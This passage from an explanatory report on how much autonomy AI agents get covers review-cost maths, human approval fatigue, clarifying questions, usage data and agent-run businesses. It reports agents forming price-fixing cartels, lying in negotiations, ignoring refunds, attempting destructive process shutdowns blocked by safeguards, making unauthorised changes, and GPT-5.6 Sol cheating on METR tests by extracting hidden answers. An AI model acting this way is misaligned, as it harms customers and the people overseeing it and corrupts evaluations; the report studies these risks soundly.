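The symbol a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action when errors don't spread. The symbol b measures how much the harm grows as more actions go unreviewed, because one mistake can feed into later actions that nobody checks either. Setting the slope of T to zero gives the cheapest share to leave unreviewed:

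a* = (c − h)/(2bh)

The formula applies when the result lies between 0 and 1. If h is greater than c, the principal should review everything.

With b set at 1.5, the book gives a* = 0.78 for an agent whose harm per action is "a third of review cost". That figure follows from harm at 0.3 of the review cost, since (1 − 0.3)/(2 × 1.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78. With exactly a third, a* is 0.67, so the principal should review a third of the actions instead of about a fifth. For harm at 0.8 of the review cost, the formula gives 0.08, which matches the book.

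Darapaneni and colleagues also claim that full autonomy is not worthwhile once errors spread, but their formula implies otherwise for low-risk work. With b at 1.5, reviewing nothing has the lowest total cost whenever the harm per action is less than a quarter of the review cost. When harm is 0.3 of the review cost, the formula recommends reviewing a fifth of actions, but this costs only 3% less than reviewing none. In this model, the exact share reviewed matters little for low-stakes work but a great deal when harm is high.

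The three researchers acknowledge that nobody has estimated these quantities for a real agent. The formula also treats every action as equally risky and every review as preventing all the harm. A principal can usually do better by sorting actions by risk and reviewing the dangerous ones, and the book recommends a separate level of autonomy for each class of action.

### How well people review

The most direct evidence on human reviewers comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. It uses the term "approval fatigue" for what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls oversight saturation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97%, and neither post explains the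 difference. Users rejected whole plans much more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude presented for approval.

If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, so a high approval rate does not prove that people review badly. To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

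An automated check, in which another AI model judges each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Reviewers this unreliable would still leave the shop losing money. Suppose the owner catches 13.6% of the orders that would lose £3,000 and turns down 3% of the good ones, in line with the 3% of requests that Claude Code users reject. The average loss falls only from £20.10 to £16.30, so she would do better to forbid such orders. Under the review-share formula, if reviewers catch only 13.6% of the harm and errors don't spread, a review is worthwhile only when the expected harm is more than seven times the cost of the review.

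The experiment probably understates what people can do when it matters to them. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own code at stake. They answered a stream of small requests, whereas the shop's owner might see one £3,000 contract a month. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the automated check, which it was introducing as the default. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic said then that the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

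Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents also makes people worse at it over time, because reviewers who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. They trace this idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They also warn that if developers treat approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later reviewers will then find mistakes harder to see.

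Their paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports their claim about fatigue within a session, but it cannot show whether people lose skill over months. They consider the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a person can judge a search result before using it, whereas a person supervising an agent authorises steps while a long plan is already under way.

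Some of their remedies would make check-ins more worthwhile. Reviewers could write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, look at related actions together, and take turns so that nobody reviews for too long. A firm could also measure k by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many its reviewers catch. However, they cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI, which could discourage vendors from adding such features.

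### Questions that supply missing information

An owner who can only approve or reject an order uses little of what she knows. If the agent asks which hobs her customers have, her answer may turn a bad order into a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew a person's preferences perfectly might need her input, because she may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't.

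Several recent experiments measure the value of such questions by removing information from a task and letting the agent ask for it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that capable models could complete from full instructions, deleted one or two important details, and compared agents with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts on a benchmark that tests how agents use software tools.

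| Model | One detail missing, no questions | One detail missing, questions allowed | Two details missing, no questions | Two details missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

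Gains on most everyday tasks would be much smaller than these 11 to 42 percentage points. Pu and colleagues deliberately included many tasks that agents could not complete without the missing details, and their simulated user knew those details. The scores also did not penalize waiting, although they list interruption, delay and loss of trust among the downsides of asking.

Programming tasks show a similar pattern. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 descriptions of software problems and had another language model that had seen the full descriptions answer the agents' questions. Asking raised the success rate by up to 74% relative to working from the short version. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with full instructions, while two weaker models reached 59% and 54%.

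The value of an answer depends on what the agent doesn't know. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that complete answers would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear and by 8 points when background information is missing or ambiguous. When constraints are unclear, such as limits on how to do the work, answers would hardly change how much of a task agents complete, but would raise compliance with the instructions by 4.5 points. The paper also estimates that agents used less computation when they cleared up ambiguous background information, but more when they had to ask about a missing goal.

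Agents often fail to ask when they should. In the coding experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the models rarely asked anything unless the instructions required it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) found the same weakness in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by altering task descriptions in a simulated science environment. The model failed 62 altered tasks that it had solved with the full description. It could have asked for the missing requirement, but in 59 of those failures it asked nothing.

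Other agents ask when there is no need. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models too few. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 156 tasks with clear instructions and counted the runs in which a model made no changes, failed the task and ended with a question. These made up between 2.6% of runs for Gemini 3 Flash and 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also completed the fewest clear tasks. So an agent that always asked would leave some work undone that it could have finished alone. But asking permission can have a benefit that success rates don't measure, because 4.1% of the successful runs included a change that nobody had authorised.

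Training can help agents ask better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model, CLARITI, to ask for information that was relevant to a programming task and that the user could be expected to know. It matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking fewer questions, 3.0 on average compared with 5.1. In *SpeakRL* (2025), training a model to ask clarifying questions raised its success rate on a set of customer-service conversations from 25.6% to 46.2% and shortened the conversations. Both results suggest that developers can reduce the number of check-ins without losing their benefit, though real users may answer less fully than the people used to train or test these systems.

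As agents improve, they will have less need to ask for information they can find themselves. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared coding tasks where the user had told the agent which files to change with tasks where the user had not. Claude Sonnet 3.5 succeeded on 60% of tasks with that information and 38% without it. For the later Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was only 67% to 61%, probably because it was better at finding the files itself. The shop's next agent may likewise find last year's sales without asking, but it still can't look up something the owner has never written down, such as a plan to stop selling frying pans in the spring.

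## How much authority do users and firms give their agents?

Usage records from Anthropic and OpenAI show that people gave agents more freedom in 2026 than in 2025. Most of that freedom is in software work, and it covers how to do a job more than what the job should be. Researchers have also tried to measure agents' freedom, and their scales help interpret the records.

### Scales of autonomy

Autonomy scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. The levels of driving automation came later. Several frameworks for AI agents have adopted the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which are based on the role left to the user.

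| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | When the agent involves the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | The agent acts only when the user calls on it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Constantly, and the user can take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | When it wants expertise or preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | When it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature |
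| 5 | Observer | The agent | Never, though the user can read its logs and switch it off |

At level 3, the kitchenware shop's agent would ask the owner what she wants from a new supplier. At level 4, it would pick one and ask her to confirm. As the level rises, the agent asks her fewer questions, but she can correct less of its work. At level 2 she can finish the work herself, at level 3 she may have to send a message asking for changes, and at level 5 she can only switch the agent off. The scale has no level for an agent that never asks questions but accepts new instructions at any time.

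Other autonomy scales rank different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which AI reaches higher levels of autonomy as it becomes more capable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* instead treats the level as a choice developers can make for an agent of any ability. *Separating Capability from Permission* defines its levels by how much accountability a firm will accept. At its third level, agents carry out several steps while people supervise and can interrupt or undo the work. At its fifth, agents have operational authority within the firm's policies. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that designers decide whether an action needs someone's approval, but whether it can be undone depends on the action itself.

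An agent's autonomy level describes its design, not how much freedom users give it in practice. The best evidence of that freedom is what agents and their users did.

### Anthropic's usage study

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on data from the company's public API and from Claude Code. Other firms use the API to build Anthropic's models into their own products. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from it, each a single action such as running code or sending a message. The calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably link one call to the next, so it can't tell how long a customer's agent works alone. In Claude Code, it can follow whole sessions. Claude classified the records by complexity, risk and human involvement, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

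In Claude Code, a turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the 99.9th-percentile length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

Claude Code users could choose to have all of the agent's actions approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's interpretation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

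That reading fits earlier interviews cited in *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), in which developers oversaw agents in four ways: control in advance, planning together, watching the work, and reviewing it afterwards. But two other explanations are possible. The chart covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. These people may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, as the company acknowledges. They leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the data can't show how many of those turns they were watching.

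On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% of calls for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. The company suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Of all calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

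Claude Code also limited its own freedom by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Only 11% of its stops were to get approval before an action, so most drew on the user's knowledge or preferences. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

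These findings come from one company's customers, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API calls. The researchers found that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 87%, 67% and 73% figures are upper limits. The opposite error is also possible, because a customer may review the work later, outside Anthropic's view. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests, and sampling by call gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps.

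### More recent figures

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on individual and team plans in auto mode, which replaces approval requests with an automated check. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point used the bypass or clicked "don't ask again" on a command. By June, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Nearly all of these rules amounted to blanket permission because they allowed any command or a programming language that can run any command.

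Users kept more control over what the agent should achieve than over how it did the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attributed each meaningful decision to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

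People who knew more about the task delegated more of it. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's, and the difference remained for similar work. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. The study left out agents running unattended, which the company says are a substantial share of activity, so it understates how much some customers delegate.

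OpenAI's records show similar growth. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that weekly users of Codex, the company's coding and office-work agent, increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The share of individual users who had asked for at least one job that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold, reaching 25.6% in May according to Virtualization Review (2026). A model estimated those hours using data from users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on it. An agent may finish such a job sooner or come back with questions, so an eight-hour job doesn't necessarily mean eight hours without a check-in.

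More than 10% of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share running at least two is less clear. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) gives a company figure of over 60% running more than one task at once at some point in the day. But figures from the paper, summarised by Daniel Vaughan (2026) on his blog about Codex, show that 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of organisational users ran no simultaneous agents in one week of June. The two counts may define simultaneous work differently. The paper's count is safer to rely on because it separates types of user and states the week it covers.

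OpenAI's own staff delegate much more. *How agents are transforming work* reports that the top 1% of daily users at the company regularly generate more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, equivalent to at least two and a half agents running around the clock. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the models well, so their habits show how much people can delegate without these obstacles.

### Do users hold their agents back too much?

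Anthropic concluded from its February data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It compared the longest Claude Code turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

That comparison is weak evidence of how much freedom users are withholding. METR's figure measures how long the tasks would take a person, and an agent may do them much faster. It also comes from tests in which half the attempts could fail without consequences. The company warns that the two measures are not directly comparable. Many turns are probably short because the user asked for something small, such as changing one line of code, and not because the user was restricting the agent.

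The company also argues that if better models alone had lengthened the longest turns, the length would have jumped with each release, but it rose smoothly. Growing trust would explain the smooth rise, but so would more ambitious requests or improvements to the software around the model. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Newer models arrived in those months, so people may have stepped in less because the work was better. In that case, the drop wouldn't show that they had been too cautious in August.

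Auto mode is a more useful test because it removes the wait for a person without requiring a better model. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests. This suggests that waiting for approval had reduced their output. However, the adopters chose to switch and may have differed from other customers, and pull requests are an imperfect measure of finished software.

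There was no sign that using auto mode made sessions less safe. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions only, so the comparison could mislead if the systems flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

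Auto mode does not give Claude full authority, and withholding unlimited permission was the right choice in two cases within Anthropic. In one, auto mode blocked Claude from shutting down many processes at once. Together with deletions Claude had planned, the shutdown would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In the other, it stopped Claude from posting an internal report on a public site after an upload failed.

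Users seem to lose value when they approve routine steps by hand, but they have good reason to withhold authority over the few actions that could do lasting damage. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible and Claude Code averages about ten actions per prompt, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about once every 12 prompts. This assumes that irreversible actions are about as common in Claude Code as in the API traffic, and that the agent can recognise them beforehand. Even if the true rate were several times higher, the user would face far fewer questions than under step-by-step approval.

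### What firms report

Surveys of firms mostly record whether they use agents and reveal little about how much authority the agents have. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey report (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), draws on a survey of 1,719 people conducted between 4 May and 8 June. Among respondents at firms with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller firms stayed at 22%.

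Use within any one department is much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary of the survey, gives 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing. Software engineering ranks third in the survey but first by a wide margin in Anthropic's data. Those data count actions, so a few programming teams whose agents take thousands of small steps could make up most of the total.

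Only 37% of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025. The survey's "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its value significant, were twice as likely as others to be scaling coding agents and 2.7 times as likely to be scaling other agentic AI. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output, and to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. Firms reporting large gains often combine wide use of agents with rules for checking them. But this group had only 92 respondents, and we can't tell from the survey whether human checks or the other practices raised profits.

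The answers are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. "Scaling agents" could also describe either a firm whose agents stop at every step or one whose agents run all night.

Johnston and colleagues report that 17.3% of organisational users of OpenAI's products used Codex in a 28-day period, compared with under 1% of individual users and nearly all OpenAI staff. These shares should be similar if only the quality of the model mattered. The researchers suggest that firms differ so much because of differences in access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and the firm's ability to review what the agent produces.

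### What drives delegation and what holds it back

The clearest reason to give agents more authority is that people have limited attention for answering agents' questions, and running several agents at once produces more of them. Some of the customers that Anthropic describes had already found ways to avoid these questions. The software firm Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks entirely.

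Agents are also useful when nobody is at work. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, uses auto mode for research agents that run overnight and return finished changes for engineers to review in the morning. An agent that had to stop and ask a question during the night would sit idle until someone answered.

Liability gives firms a reason to limit their agents' authority. *Separating Capability from Permission* predicts that most real applications will stay at its first three levels, where agents remain under human supervision. Vendors are more cautious with firms than with individual users. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for other customers in August, it kept the feature optional for enterprise customers so that their administrators could review the change. Some firms are also legally required to keep a person in charge.

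Irreversible errors matter more in some fields than in others. Programmers can test code and undo a change, but checking a legal opinion or a diagnosis may take as much skill as producing it. Anthropic suggests that this could slow the growth of trust in agents in law, medicine and finance. Cost is another limit, because an agent runs up more charges the longer it works. About one in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI.

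The effect of publicised accidents is harder to establish. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) say in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, arguably raised attention and concern to new highs in early 2026. Codex use still grew fivefold in the first half of that year. Bad publicity may have made some firms more cautious without this showing in total use, and none of the usage data separates its effect from that of the other restraints.

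### Independence or reliability?

No study here offered buyers a choice between a more independent agent and a more reliable one at different prices. Their behaviour suggests that they want independence on routine work and will give up some of it for protection against serious mistakes. Claude Code users approve nearly all individual commands but reject whole plans much more often, so they still use their authority when a decision affects the whole job. Gusto could have let its engineers keep bypassing the checks, but it chose a system that blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions. But the quarter of sessions that started with every check bypassed suggest that some users value speed more than that protection, or don't expect to need it.

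Prices are no clearer as evidence. Anthropic used to charge for the extra computation for its automated check but dropped the charge when it made auto mode the default, so auto mode's spread since then doesn't show what customers would pay for the check alone. Buyers also have trouble comparing products on reliability. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. A buyer can see within a day how often an agent interrupts her, but may need months of use to learn how often it makes a serious mistake. Independence is therefore easier to advertise, even to customers who care more about reliability.

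## Do agents with broad mandates earn more in business?

Usage records show how much freedom people give their agents, but not whether agents with more freedom earn more. Several experiments address this more directly by putting an agent in charge of a small business and measuring how much money it ends up with. Most of them give every agent the same broad mandate, so they mainly compare models. We have to infer the effect of a narrower mandate from how the agents succeeded and failed.

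### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built the best known of these experiments. *Vending-Bench* (2025), a paper by its founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each step was easy, but the agents often performed worse as the simulation went on. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has a simulated year to increase its bank balance as much as it can. It chooses stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers who may try to cheat it, and deals with late deliveries.

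Scores have risen quickly. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into just over $8,000 on average in February 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra was averaging $15,515, Claude Opus 5 $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619. Each figure is an average of only five runs. Andon Labs reports Opus 5's score as $11,182 plus or minus $2,094, so its $245 lead over the older Opus 4.7 may be due to chance.

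An agent can therefore run a simple simulated business for a year without asking anyone. We can't tell from the scores whether it earns more than an agent that asks, because every model on the leaderboard has the same mandate. Other researchers have built similar tests around online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026) classifies these tests by the number and type of shops, but not by how much the agent may decide alone. It notes that the tests score agents mainly on the money they accumulate.

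### A real shop with more checks

Anthropic and Andon Labs also set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first shopkeeper, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the partners then moved Claudius to newer models, gave it better tools and appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. After that, the shop rarely had a losing week, and the business opened machines in New York and London.

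Cash, the shop's chief executive, was supposed to act as a check on Claudius. It told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval and that nothing should sell below a 50% margin. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved about 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers, refusing just over a hundred. That rate is not far below the 93 to 97% at which people approve Claude Code's requests. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost more than discounts because the shop gives up the whole sale. Anthropic thinks the shop may have begun to make money in spite of Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

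Anthropic had more success with another check, which required Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes. The check takes almost no time, because the agent consults its own tools instead of waiting for a person.

In both phases, Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface so that Claudius always had to check with a human before buying anything. Both the shop that lost money and the one that became profitable therefore deferred to humans on purchases.

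People also had to correct mistakes that the agents hadn't noticed. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a member of staff as a security officer for $10 an hour. The pay was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to make the offer. The agents dropped both plans when somebody objected. A rule to ask when unsure would probably not have caught the onion contract, because neither agent was unsure.

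It is impossible to tell how much the added checks contributed to the recovery, because the models, tools and instructions changed during the same period and Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Customers who set out to exploit the agents could still ruin the business. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested the system in their newsroom, it spent its money on a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, Futurism reports.

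Andon Labs has since given agents broader mandates over real businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees. The shop had lost about $13,000 by April, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the weekend. It estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, with half going to the $7,500 monthly rent. In an account from September, reposted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a visitor reported finding no customers.

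Early results were better at a Stockholm café that Andon Labs had another agent run. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers only the first two weeks, which is too short a time to judge whether a café is profitable. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives agents even more freedom, letting them invent their own businesses and compete for real profit. Eight of the businesses listed there had made 11 sales between them and lost $1,142. None of these ventures has a matching business run by a person or by an agent that must ask permission, so the losses can't be attributed to the broad mandate. They do suggest that a high score in a simulated year is a poor guide to earnings in a real one.

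### Agents competing with each other

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of the simulation, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

A contest in July 2026 matched GPT-5.6 Sol against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog, Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. At the agreed price, each seller would earn 65 cents from each of about a third of the customers. By undercutting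 the others, Sol could hope to earn 64 cents from nearly all of them until the others noticed.

Sol won with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law but later proposed similar arrangements.

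The two leading agents also differed in how much they refunded to customers. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while Sol paid $655. If Sol's figure is also a total for six runs, refunds cost it about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance, so an owner who required her agent to honour refunds would have given up very little. However, Sol was far from consistently honest, and its lead of about $400 is small compared with the usual variation between runs.

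Earlier contests gave broadly similar results. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing in five Arena runs. It finished behind both GPT-5.5, which never accepted a price-fixing offer, and Claude Opus 4.8, which sometimes did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

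Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes the lower earnings mostly to poor judgement. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, left its vending machine mostly empty and refused to lower its prices when sales stopped. An owner who reviewed new suppliers might have prevented much of the fraud. But Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and Andon Labs had caught it lying in negotiations, so some of its advantage may have come from dishonesty.

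The Arena makes rule-breaking more profitable than it would be in most real markets. Agents could report problems to management, but every message got the same automatic reply saying that someone might or might not act on it, and nobody ever did. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. A real shop that did this would face bad reviews, reversed card payments and perhaps a fine. Even with this advantage, the worst offenders didn't win.

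Some of the misconduct may occur only because the models suspect that no real people are affected. Fable 5 justified skipping a payment to a customer by saying that customers were part of the simulation. According to TechFeed, Petersson responded that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a benchmark from real work. Only days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic's tests had ranked Opus 5 as less deceptive than Anthropic's other recent models. So an agent's conduct in a standard audit may not predict its conduct under a profit target.

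Models have colluded outside vending machine businesses too. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, they traded in a simulated auction where they could message each other. All of them used the messages to agree on minimum prices, and some took turns at the profitable trades, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. If owners gave agents that freedom in a real market, the agents might well earn more for a while, but at customers' expense and at the risk of prosecution. A rule against discussing prices with competitors would remove that income without slowing the agent.

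### What training for sales does to honesty

The vending agents were instructed to pursue profit. Developers can also build this goal into a model by training it on what customers choose. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three simulated markets: product sales, elections and social media.

In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for the same product. Twenty customers simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini chose the pitch they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons. The trained models then competed against their original versions on new products, while GPT-4o checked every pitch for false claims.

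| Model and training | Gain in win rate over the original, in percentage points | Pitches with false claims before training | Pitches with false claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches only | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, with text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |

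False claims increased in all four cases, but larger increases didn't go with larger sales gains. Llama trained on winning pitches gained the most sales and had the smallest increase in false claims, while Qwen made more false claims but its sales barely rose. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The 14% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%.

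The effect was larger in the other markets. Qwen's social media posts gained the most engagement, 7.5 points, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the election task, disinformation rose for both models, from 5.1–5.7% of campaign messages to 6.4–7.2%. But Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training for approval often makes these models less truthful, but it can also make their output more popular without increasing disinformation.

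The sales gains carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with a different simulated audience, which is a useful check but weaker than a replication by other researchers on larger models. The Arena results offer some support from newer models, although those models were following instructions and had not been trained on vending.

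After text feedback, one in 38 of Llama's pitches contained a false claim. At that rate, a person who had to approve every pitch would read about 37 accurate ones for each one with a false claim. Automatically checking pitches against the product description would probably be cheaper and slow the agent much less.

### When broken rules count as success

An agent's measured ability can also depend on whether rule-breaking counts. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would have to pass.

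METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated gives 71 hours, but the uncertainty range is 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remains for the longest tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust. Based on other evidence, it believes Sol is not significantly ahead of the best models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

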